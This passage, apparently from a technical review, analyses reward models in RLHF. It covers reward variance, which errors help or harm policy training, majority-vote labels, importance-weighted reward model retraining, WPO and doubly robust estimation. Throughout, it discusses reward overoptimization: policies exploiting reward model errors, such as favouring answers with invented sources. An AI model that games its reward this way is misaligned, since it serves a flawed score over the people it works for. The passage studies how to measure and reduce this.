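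More important for overoptimization, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy at every stage of training. Calibration error can't be smaller than this average gap, so the steady underestimate appears to make up most of the 0.074 error. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the responses to each prompt, so an underestimate shared by all of them has no effect on the update.

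The policy's accuracy on MATH500, a held-out set of 500 problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards gave 72.8%. Training with the comparison judge gave 75.5%, even though its calibration error was almost twice as large. With one run of each, the 1.3-point difference between the two judges could be chance. In 57% of the groups of eight responses, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, so a more accurate judge could not have helped there.

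Several features of the experiment probably helped the judge:

- Whether a final answer is correct is a matter of fact, and one that a capable model can often work out for itself. A judge of helpfulness has to predict people's preferences.
- The judge was about fifteen times the size of the policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that much of the benefit may come from a strong judge teaching a weak policy.
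- The correction came from responses to the same kind of problem, though other models had written them.
- Training was short. Raychev and colleagues' story-writing policy deteriorated only after more than 300 steps.

Switching to harder prompts damaged the judge's calibration more than 100 steps of training had. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran a second experiment on the 1,758 training problems that the initial policy solved at most three times in eight, adding partial credit for attempts that began well. The judge's average predicted probability of a correct answer was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. The judge still separated right from wrong answers well, but its calibration correction was based on responses of mixed difficulty and no longer suited a set with so many wrong answers. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the same problems with the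 answer key.

The judge doesn't need an answer key, so the method can run on tasks that lack one, but there is no evidence yet that it works on them. On code written by other models, answers that the judge rated above 0.9 passed the tests only 74% of the time, perhaps because a model that reads code without running it can miss a rare case. Refitting the correction on 100 labeled code answers reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. On two benchmarks of preference pairs, an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters gave better probabilities than the judge. For essays or advice, the 100 labels would have to come from people, and could only show that the judge matched those people's opinions. The reinforcement learning results come from one small policy, one subject and one random seed, and both researchers work for the company that makes the judge.

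### Accurate scores that are too close together

PPO responds to the size of the scores as well as their order, so accuracy would be an incomplete guide even if a developer measured it on the current policy's responses at every step. Razin and colleagues show that policy-gradient training also depends on reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores across the policy's responses to a prompt.

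The reason is visible in the simplest kind of policy, which has a separate adjustable number, a logit, for each response. Raising a response's logit makes the response more probable. Under policy-gradient training without a KL penalty, each logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\,\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. The difference in brackets is the advantage. If all the likely responses have almost the same score, all their advantages are close to zero and the policy hardly moves.

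Take three equally likely responses with true values of 1, 0.1 and 0. Reward model P scores them 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, which is the correct order. Reward model Q scores them 1, 0 and 0.1, so it gets one pair in three wrong. From the formula, the average true value initially rises at a rate of $\sum_y \pi(y)^2 (r(y)-\bar r)(r^*(y)-\bar r^*)$:

$$\text{P (100\% accurate):}\quad \tfrac{1}{9}\big(0.02 \times 0.633 + 0 + 0.02 \times 0.367\big) = 0.0022$$

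$$\text{Q (67\% accurate):}\quad \tfrac{1}{9}\big(0.633 \times 0.633 + 0.367 \times 0.267 + 0.267 \times 0.367\big) = 0.066$$

The policy learns 30 times as fast from the less accurate reward model, because that model misranks only two responses of nearly equal value and scores the best response far above both.

A developer could fix this example by multiplying P's scores by 25. A single multiplier doesn't work if the reward model separates responses clearly on some prompts and barely on others, because the prompts with clear separation would dominate the updates. Dividing each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, as GRPO often does, gives prompts similar weight but also amplifies any noise in small differences.

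Razin and colleagues' theorem covers language models in general. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the guaranteed minimum time increases by a factor of 10. This bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, however accurate the reward model is.

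They tested the idea on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model described earlier. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and that model's own responses, and put all scores on a common scale. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing the gold model's scores together without changing their order.

| Reward used in training | Variance on the initial policy's responses | Accuracy on the initial policy's responses |
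|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% |
| Gold model, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed gold model raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training against one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training against the gold model itself. After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the initial policy's responses. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was higher, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and the negative one is largely due to the squeezed model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow.

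High variance doesn't make up for inaccuracy. In a second experiment with public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the gold reward didn't rise with it. With longer training, the gold reward also levelled off sooner under imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. Variance mainly affects how quickly the policy changes, while the errors influence which outputs it comes to favour. Best-of-N selection doesn't update the policy, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there. Low variance is therefore one possible reason for the poor PPO result of Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward model, though they didn't measure it.

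Reward variance also depends on the policy. In the experiment with public reward models, which reward model produced the highest gold reward depended on the initial policy. A reward model that gives clearly different scores to a weak policy's responses might score a strong policy's responses nearly equally.

### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy gives every misordered pair the same weight. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies errors by how they affect the true reward during policy-gradient training. Some are harmful, some are harmless, and some speed up learning. The formula for the logits explains most of this classification.

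An error is usually harmless if the response still scores below the policy's average, because its advantage is then negative and training makes the response rarer. In the earlier A/B/C example, if type C, the answers with invented sources, had scored 0.2 instead of 2, the reward model would still have wrongly ranked C above B, which would have lowered its accuracy. But the data policy's average score would have been 0.49, so training would still have made C rarer.

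An error on a very rare response is also harmless, at least for a while, because the response's logit changes in proportion to its probability. If the other responses score about the same as each other, an overrated response with initial probability $\pi_0$ and advantage $A$ takes roughly $1/(\pi_0 A)$ units of time to become common. With an advantage of 2, that is 25 units for a response that starts at 2%, and 500,000 for one that starts at one in a million.

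This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a one-in-a-million error took over 99.8% of the optimal policy's responses. That calculation describes the exact solution of the penalized objective, while the formula describes how long training takes to get near it. Best-of-N selection and short training runs may stop long before a rare error matters.

This protection is limited. Shang and colleagues prove that the error has little effect up to time $T$ if the initial probability is small enough, but the probability their theorem requires shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows. Language models also don't have a separate logit for each response, so a policy can reach rare responses through a series of more common ones, as in the earlier confident-tone example.

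Errors that help are more surprising. Suppose a policy gives a poor answer 69% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time, with true values of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the scores are exactly right, the average is 0.16, and the logits of the better answers initially rise at these rates:

$$\text{mediocre: } 0.30 \times (0.5 - 0.16) = 0.102, \qquad \text{excellent: } 0.01 \times (1 - 0.16) = 0.0084$$

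The mediocre answer's logit rises twelve times as fast as the excellent answer's. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, the average score is close to 0.5, so that answer's advantage is almost zero, while the excellent answer is still too rare to gain much. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall in this state for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre answer a score of 0, only the excellent answer would have a positive advantage, and training would not stall.

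The same mechanism makes some moderate errors harmful. The policy will never settle on a bad answer that wrongly receives a middling score, but that answer can gain probability during training and slow progress toward the best answer. Shang and colleagues conclude that credit for partly correct answers can also do harm if the initial policy produces them noticeably more often than fully correct ones. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment on hard problems, adding partial credit to the answer key caused no visible harm. The policy trained with partial credit reached 75.7% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% with the answer key alone, a difference too small to count as a benefit.

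The proofs apply to a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact gradients. To test whether the categories are useful in practice, Shang and colleagues redefined accuracy to give more weight to harmful misorderings. Across several families of language models, the new measures usually predicted the outcome of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but their correlation with the outcome was still sometimes weak.

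### Errors that point the same way

A training step combines responses to many prompts, so errors on different prompts can cancel. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how much of the damage disappears this way. They studied a reward that needs no answer key. The policy answers each math problem 16 times, and its most common answer counts as correct. This majority vote is often wrong. They compared the update that the vote would produce with the "gold update" that the true answers would produce for the same responses, on problems where the policy gave both right and wrong answers.

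One of their comparisons tests labels that come from an older policy. After 20 steps of training, they labeled the policy's responses using either its own majority answers or those of the frozen model it had started from. The two sets of labels were about equally accurate, with the correct answer on 35% and 33% of problems respectively. But the update from the current policy's labels went 98% as far in the gold direction as the gold update, while the update from the frozen model's labels went only 63% as far.

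Wilson and colleagues link the gap to the policy's answers becoming more concentrated during training. The gap likely arises because the frozen model's most common answer to a problem is sometimes one that the current policy now rarely gives. Few responses then earn a reward, and the problem contributes little to the update. The comparison covers one model at one checkpoint, and its labels come from votes rather than a learned reward model, but both kinds of label become less useful when the policy moves away from the responses they came from.

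The vote can be wrong so often and still work because its errors are largely unrelated. If the errors on $B$ prompts push the policy in unrelated directions, their sum grows only like $\sqrt{B}$, while the correct parts of the update share a direction, so their sum grows like $B$. With 256 prompts, the errors grow by a factor of 16 and the correct parts by a factor of 256. Errors that share a direction also grow like $B$, so a larger batch doesn't shrink them relative to the correct parts.

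To separate the number of errors from their pattern, Wilson and colleagues took correct labels and flipped some of them. In one version they chose the flips at random. In the other they marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect answers as right. The table gives the estimated cosine between the resulting update and the gold update for a very large batch. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. (Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.)

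| Share of labels flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Flipping labels at random shrinks the expected update without changing its direction. If each label is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected update is $1 - 2\varepsilon$ times the gold update, so flipping 30% of the labels reduces it to 40% of its size. Flipping the same share of labels based on response length moves the update slightly away from the gold direction.

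A learned reward model's errors are more like the flips by length. If it overrates confident answers, it does so on every prompt. Wilson and colleagues tested a public reward model with 3 billion parameters on the same math responses and found a cosine of 0.982 (95% interval 0.974 to 0.991). The shortfall from 1 is small, but larger batches don't remove it. They measured it on the initial policy's responses, before the policy had any chance to exploit the reward model.

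Updating a policy in nearly the right direction at each step doesn't guarantee a good final policy. Wilson and colleagues trained one policy with the majority vote and another with the true answers. They measured how often the most common of 64 sampled answers to each MATH500 problem was right. Before training, this was 74.7%. After 20 steps, it was 77.2% for the policy trained with the majority vote and 84.5% for the one trained with the true answers. The vote's errors at successive steps tended slightly to point the same way, so they accumulated a little faster than independent errors would. A frozen reward model's errors should accumulate faster still, because its preferences are the same at every step.

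## Can importance weighting repair a reward model trained on older responses?

Importance weighting is meant to repair a frozen reward model without new labels. The developer retrains the model on the old comparisons but gives more weight to pairs of responses that the current policy would be likely to write. In theory this corrects for the change of policy, but the weights for long responses are so uneven that researchers have to flatten them. In the main test on language models, they made the weights nearly equal.

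### The weighted preference loss

The developer wants the average loss on pairs from the current policy $\pi$ but has pairs from the data policy. Under either policy, the probability of a labeled pair is the probability of the prompt, times the probability of each response, times the probability that the annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. When one divides the current policy's version by the data policy's version, the prompt and the annotator's choice cancel:

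$$\frac{p(x)\,\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}{p(x)\,\pi_{\text{data}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{data}}(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)} = w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)$$

So the weight of a pair is the product of the two responses' importance weights, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

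The cancellation assumes the prompts and the annotators' standards stay the same. The developer also needs the data policy's probability for every stored response. This is easy to compute for an in-house model but usually impossible for text from people or closed models.

In the A/B/C example, pairs that contain a type C answer (fluent, with invented sources) make up 7.5% of the mixed pairs in the dataset. After weighting, they account for 93% of the loss. If the original reward model ranked A and B well but made more errors on type C as a result, the weighted fit would reduce those errors and rank A and B less well.

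### How many pairs are left?

The weighted loss is correct on average, but a few heavy pairs can dominate it. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[w^2]}$$

The approximation holds because the weights average 1 over the data policy's responses. With the example's weights (0.71 for A, 0.10 for B and 30 for C), the mean squared weight is 18.26 for single responses and 333 for pairs, so 1,000 single responses are worth about 55, and 1,000 pairs about 3.

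Most of that loss of precision comes from pairs of two C answers, which have a weight of 900 and occur four times in 10,000. The reward model learns nothing from comparing two answers of equal value, so the developer could drop pairs of the same type. Then 1,000 of the remaining pairs would give about as much precision as 56 equally weighted pairs. But real responses don't come with type labels, so developers can rarely do this.

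An effective sample size computed from a dataset can also be far too high. In a sample of 50 responses, there is a 36% chance that none is of type C. The only weights are then 0.71 and 0.10, and the formula gives about 32, whereas the approximation with the true mean square gives less than 3. The average weight can reveal the problem, because it would be about 0.41 instead of 1. A low average suggests that much of the current policy's output consists of responses the dataset lacks, which reweighting cannot supply.

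### Long responses

A language model's probability for a response is a product over tokens, so the importance weight is one too. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it in this form to weight examples for supervised fine-tuning:

$$w(x,y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If each token multiplies the mean squared weight by 1.01, then after 200 tokens the mean square is 7.3 for a response and 54 for a pair, so 1,000 pairs have an effective sample size of about 19. If each token multiplies it by 1.05, the mean squares are about 17,000 and 300 million. A large dataset can therefore have a tiny effective sample size even when the two policies differ only slightly at each token.

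Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, also note that the variance of whole-response weights can grow exponentially with length when a policy is trained on responses from older policies. Policy-gradient methods usually avoid multiplying the token ratios together by weighting each token with its own ratio. This biases the gradient, but in the experiments by Bai and colleagues it worked better than whole-response weights or no weights. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) finds that the token-level ratio is an inaccurate approximation and makes training unstable when the data come from a very different policy. Reward models can't use token-level weights in any case, because the preference loss has one term for each pair of whole responses, whereas a policy update is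 a sum over tokens.

### Making the weights less extreme

Four standard remedies reduce the variance, and each introduces some bias.

- Clipping replaces any weight above a chosen limit with the limit. *EPIC* (2026) describes this as accepting controlled bias in exchange for lower variance. The bias falls on the responses whose probability has risen most, which are the ones the correction was meant to emphasize.
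- Self-normalizing divides every weight by the sum of the weights. The bias is small and disappears as the dataset grows. But multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum, so this helps to estimate a loss or an accuracy without changing which reward model fits best.
- Flattening raises each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. An exponent of 1 keeps the full correction and 0 removes it.
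- Relative weights compare the current policy with a mixture, $\pi/(\alpha\pi_{\text{data}} + (1-\alpha)\pi)$. They can never exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 10 for $\alpha = 0.9$.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that removing clipping from GRPO policy training made the gradient about 200 times as large and changed its direction considerably.

The bias from clipping, flattening and relative weights doesn't shrink with more data, because all three fit the reward model to a mix of responses somewhere between the two policies. The table shows that mix for single responses in the A/B/C example. The current policy writes type C 60% of the time.

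| Weighting | A | B | C | Share of total weight on C | Value of 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% | 1,000 |
| Full | 0.71 | 0.10 | 30 | 60% | 55 |
| Clipped at 5 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 5 | 20% | 331 |
| Relative, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.74 | 0.11 | 7.7 | 27% | 223 |
| Flattened, $\eta = 0.5$ | 0.85 | 0.32 | 5.5 | 16% | 463 |
| Flattened, $\eta = 0.001$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2% | 1,000 |

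The best-known application to language models uses an exponent of 0.001, which makes the weights practically equal, so the reward model is again fitted to the data policy's mix of responses.

### Retraining the reward model in stages

Ackermann and colleagues argued that ordinary RLHF fits the reward model to the wrong distribution after the first update, and they proposed the weighted loss as the remedy. Their method is Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling. Ideally it would retrain the reward model after every policy update, but that would cost too much, so it works in stages:

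1. Train a reward model on the preference dataset in the ordinary way, then train the policy against it with PPO. In the language experiments a stage lasts for 100,000 sampled responses.
2. Compute the probability of every stored response under the new policy, and retrain the reward model on the same pairs with importance weights.
3. Continue PPO with the new reward model. The KL penalty now measures distance from the policy at the end of the previous stage instead of the original fine-tuned model.
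4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for as many stages as desired.

The method moves the penalty's anchor because the retrained reward model should be accurate near the newer policy. It also resets PPO's optimizer and its value network, which predicts expected reward, because both were adapted to the old scores. It needs no new labels. For a policy with 1 billion parameters, three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

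Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound for the weighted fit. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the parameters fitted to $N$ weighted pairs and $\theta_\pi$ the best possible parameters for the current policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\tilde\theta) - \mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta_\pi) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C_\ell\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here $W$ is the largest weight of any pair, $C_\ell$ is the largest possible loss on a pair, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the available reward models could fit random labels on $N$ pairs. Both terms go to zero as $N$ grows, so the weighted fit is consistent where the ordinary fit is not. Setting $W = 1$ gives the usual bound for an unchanged policy.

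The second term is proportional to $W/\sqrt{N}$, so keeping it constant takes $W^2$ times as many pairs. In the A/B/C example $W$ is 900, so the guarantee requires 810,000 times as many. The mean squared weight gives a less pessimistic factor of 333, but both are impractical. The bound also covers only the reward model. As Ackermann and colleagues point out, it doesn't ensure that the policy converges to the best one.

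The first test of the method was a toy problem where each "response" is just two numbers. The true reward is a wavy surface, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units, too small to represent it. Ordinary PPO improved at first and then got worse as the reward model became inaccurate. With unflattened importance weights and three stages, the policy came close to the best possible reward. The importance weights therefore work as the theory predicts in this setting, where responses are very short and the reward model is clearly misspecified.

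In the language model experiments, they used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters to label about 278,000 pairs. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the judge preferred the policy's response to a reference response from the dataset. The gold model was the judge in every row except the last, where GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, both labeled the pairs and judged the responses.

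| Task and policy | Ordinary training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summarization, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summarization, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |
| Summarization, Pythia 1B, GPT-4.1 nano | 57.0 | 62.9 | 70.4 |

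Only the first row averages more than one run. It averages three, with standard deviations of 2 to 3 points. The gains on summarization are well above that, but the gains on chat are too small to establish from single runs.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights?

The method as a whole clearly helped, at least on summarization. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the improvement to a more accurate reward model, but their settings suggest a different explanation, though they did not run the experiment that would settle the question.

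All the main language experiments used a flattening exponent of 0.001. With this exponent alone, a pair that the current policy is $e^{100}$ times as likely as the data policy to write gets a weight of $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1. The main experiments also used relative weights with $\alpha = 0.9$, which cap the ratio at 10 before the exponent applies, so no pair could have a weight above $10^{0.001} \approx 1.002$. The ratio has no matching floor, so a pair that the current policy is $e^{100}$ times less likely to write gets a weight of about 0.90. The reward model was therefore trained on the old dataset with slightly less weight on pairs the policy had become much less likely to write and almost no extra weight on pairs it had become more likely to write.

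Ackermann and colleagues justify the exponent of 0.001 by saying that it gives roughly the geometric mean of the token ratios, because their chat responses have 106 tokens. But for 106 tokens, the geometric mean corresponds to an exponent of $1/106$, or about 0.01, which is ten times as large. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy-training method, GSPO, that does use the geometric mean.

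In single runs with two stages and no relative weights, the win rate didn't vary in any regular way with the strength of the weights. Exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. If the weights were responsible for the gain, one would expect the win rate to depend on their strength.

Another set of single runs on Pythia 1B isolates the other parts of the method:

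| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value network and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL anchor moved, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the anchor accounts for 7.9 of the 9 points gained with two stages, and the remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between runs. A third stage adds another 3.1 points. Weakening the original KL penalty alone also improved PPO, but by less than the full method, so moving the anchor seems to do more than allow extra drift.

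Some of the remaining gain could come from retraining itself. Two networks fitted to the same pairs make somewhat different errors, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first network's errors may score lower under the second. Retraining the reward model with every weight set to 1 would separate this effect from the effect of weighting. Without that comparison, the language experiments are good evidence for training in stages with a moving anchor, but only weak evidence that importance weighting repaired the reward model.

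### Do weights still matter in a large network?

Full-strength weights might also do little in a large reward model. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image and text classifiers with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but after enough passes through the data, networks trained with very different class weights classified test images in similar proportions, with no clear relation to the weights.

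Importance weights determine where a misspecified model makes its errors, but a large network can fit every training example, so it doesn't have to trade accuracy on some examples for accuracy on others. Byrd and Lipton drew on a theorem for linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss. If a line separates the training examples perfectly, gradient descent moves toward the line with the widest margin, which depends on the examples' positions, not their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a more formal account of how the weights' effect fades.

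Byrd and Lipton also flipped 5% of the labels, but this didn't restore the effect of the importance weights, because the networks memorized the flipped labels too. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the effect, and so did batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. The strength of the correction therefore depends on a regularization setting unrelated to the change of policy. Removing examples from one class did change the predictions, so discarding pairs that the current policy would hardly ever write may work better than giving them a low weight.

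Despite this result, importance weights may well still affect a reward model, because its training is short. In the text experiment, which fine-tuned the language model BERT, predictions under the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four passes, and reward model training is similarly brief. The experiments also weighted whole classes, not individual examples by their probability under a policy. Still, they suggest that a weighted reward model could lose its correction if training continued until the network had memorized its pairs.

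### Weighting the pairs in DPO

Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), from Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), applies weights directly to the DPO loss. If one sampled pairs from the current policy and kept only those in the labeled dataset, each pair would appear in proportion to $\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)$, so WPO bases the pair's weight on that product. Because whole-response probabilities are tiny, WPO replaces each one with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. It also divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that point, so that the policy's own responses get weights near 1.

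Ackermann and colleagues object that these weights ignore the data policy. Responses that the data policy wrote often appear more often in the dataset, so they count for too much unless the weights are divided by $\pi_{\text{data}}$. If each type in the A/B/C example is a single response, multiplying the dataset's shares of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 by the current policy's probabilities of 0.35, 0.05 and 0.60 gives type C about 6% of the total weight instead of the correct 60%. The weights would be correct only if the data policy wrote every response equally often. Ackermann and colleagues accept them as a reasonable heuristic when the data policy is unknown, as it was here, because other models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 had written the responses.

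Zhou and colleagues tested importance weighting on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of instruction following. Averaged over five seeds, weighting raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4% for a Mistral model, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for a Llama 3 model. Weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as weighting by both, while weighting by the preferred response alone was usually worse than plain DPO. The derivation treats the two responses symmetrically, so the benefit probably doesn't come just from matching the current policy's distribution. A simpler explanation is that DPO makes rejected responses less likely, which is most useful for mistakes the policy actually makes.

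Later tests were less favorable. WPO beat DPO in only three of six comparisons by Ackermann and colleagues, although they describe it as a consistent improvement. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, trained a speech model to prefer real recordings to its own output. Before this training, a speech recognizer got 3.9% of the model's words wrong. At $\beta = 0.1$, the error rate rose to 4.6% with DPO and 4.8% with WPO, and at $\beta = 0.01$ it rose to 29.8% with DPO and 25.6% with WPO.

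In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) restore the missing denominator, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They multiply the DPO loss by the product of the two responses' ratios $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the correct weight if the reference policy generated the dataset's responses. They then cap this product, and a cap of about 2.7 worked best. On summarization with a gold reward model and a weak KL penalty, DPO peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined, while the weighted version kept improving or levelled off. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's responses to the dataset's preferred ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO's.

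Here too the benefit may come from smaller updates rather than a corrected distribution. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the average ratio fell during training. As the policy moved away from the stored responses, their weights shrank toward zero and the updates became smaller, much like stopping training early. As in the sample of 50 responses, a falling average is a warning that the policy's probability has moved to responses that the dataset doesn't contain. The weights kept the policy from drifting further but gave it no information about those responses.

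### Learning the weights from a small labeled set

The difficulties so far come from computing weights as ratios of probabilities. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the weights using a small labeled set from the target distribution. The method trains a reward model on the weighted pairs, measures its loss on the target set, and calculates how that loss would change if each training pair counted slightly more or less. It then adjusts the weights and repeats. This doesn't require knowing who wrote the responses, and it can reduce the influence of bad labels, which probability ratios can't do.

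Driss and colleagues' large dataset had about 155,000 comparisons by visitors to Arena, the voting website formerly called Chatbot Arena. The target set had 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and coding, labeled by qualified annotators or automatic checks. An unweighted reward model had an average loss of 0.663 on separate test pairs from the target domain, barely better than the 0.693 that guessing would give. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. Most of the work used a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but weights learned at that size also helped when they trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters.

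A developer who has labels from the target domain could simply train on them. Driss and colleagues compared ways of using different numbers of target pairs. For every number they tested, the lowest test loss came from using 250 pairs to guide the weights and adding the rest to the training data. They also prove, for a simplified linear model, that selecting examples can help under pure covariate shift, where every label in the large dataset is correct. In the same model, training on all the old data and then fine-tuning on the target set leaves an error that more old data doesn't remove.

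Driss and colleagues did not optimize a policy against these reward models, and their target domains stayed fixed. In RLHF, the target set would have to contain labeled pairs from the current policy, and it would go out of date as the policy changed. Learned weights therefore reduce the number of new labels a developer needs but still require some, whereas probability ratios require none.

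## What does doubly robust estimation add?

Besides retraining a reward model, developers can use importance weights to estimate how good the current policy is from labels that people gave to an older policy's responses. This is called off-policy evaluation. A doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a reward model, and on average it gives the right answer if either one is correct. In RLHF usually neither is correct, and the combined estimate can then be worse than the reward model's alone. The same formula is much more useful when the labels are on the current policy's own responses.

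### Three estimators

Suppose the data policy generated $n$ responses $y_i$, each with a label $R_i$ that equals the true reward on average. The goal is to estimate the current policy's value, $V = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*]$.

The direct method samples $m$ new responses $y'_j$ from the current policy and averages the reward model's scores:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r(x_j, y'_j)$$

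Importance sampling ignores the reward model and reweights the old labels. Here $\hat w_i$ is the weight that the developer computes, which may differ from the true weight $w_i$:

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat w_i\, R_i$$

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and adds a weighted average of the reward model's residuals, the differences between label and score on the old responses:

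$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V_{\text{DM}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat w_i\,\big(R_i - r(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

Survey statisticians used estimators of this form in the 1970s. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, applied them to problems such as online advertising, where a company learns whether a user clicked the ad it showed but not whether they would have clicked another. They point out that the direct method fits its reward model without information about the policy it will evaluate, so the model may be accurate mainly for actions the new policy never takes.

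### Why one correct model is enough

Write $\epsilon = r - r^*$ for the reward model's error, as before. The direct method's average error is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\epsilon]$, which equals $\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[w\,\epsilon]$. The added term has an average of $-\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\hat w\,\epsilon]$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_{\text{DR}}\big] = V + \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[w\,\epsilon] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\hat w\,\epsilon] = V + \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(w-\hat w)\,\epsilon\big]$$

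The bias is the average of the error in the weight times the error in the score. It is therefore zero if either the weights are right ($w - \hat w = 0$ everywhere) or the scores are right ($\epsilon = 0$ everywhere). If both are slightly wrong, the product of their errors is smaller still, provided that neither error is large on some rare type of response.

The derivation relies on two conditions. The data policy must give some probability to every response the current policy can generate, since otherwise no weight is correct. The labeled responses must also be separate from those used to train the reward model. A large network can memorize its training labels, and its residuals on them would then be close to zero even if it scored other responses badly.

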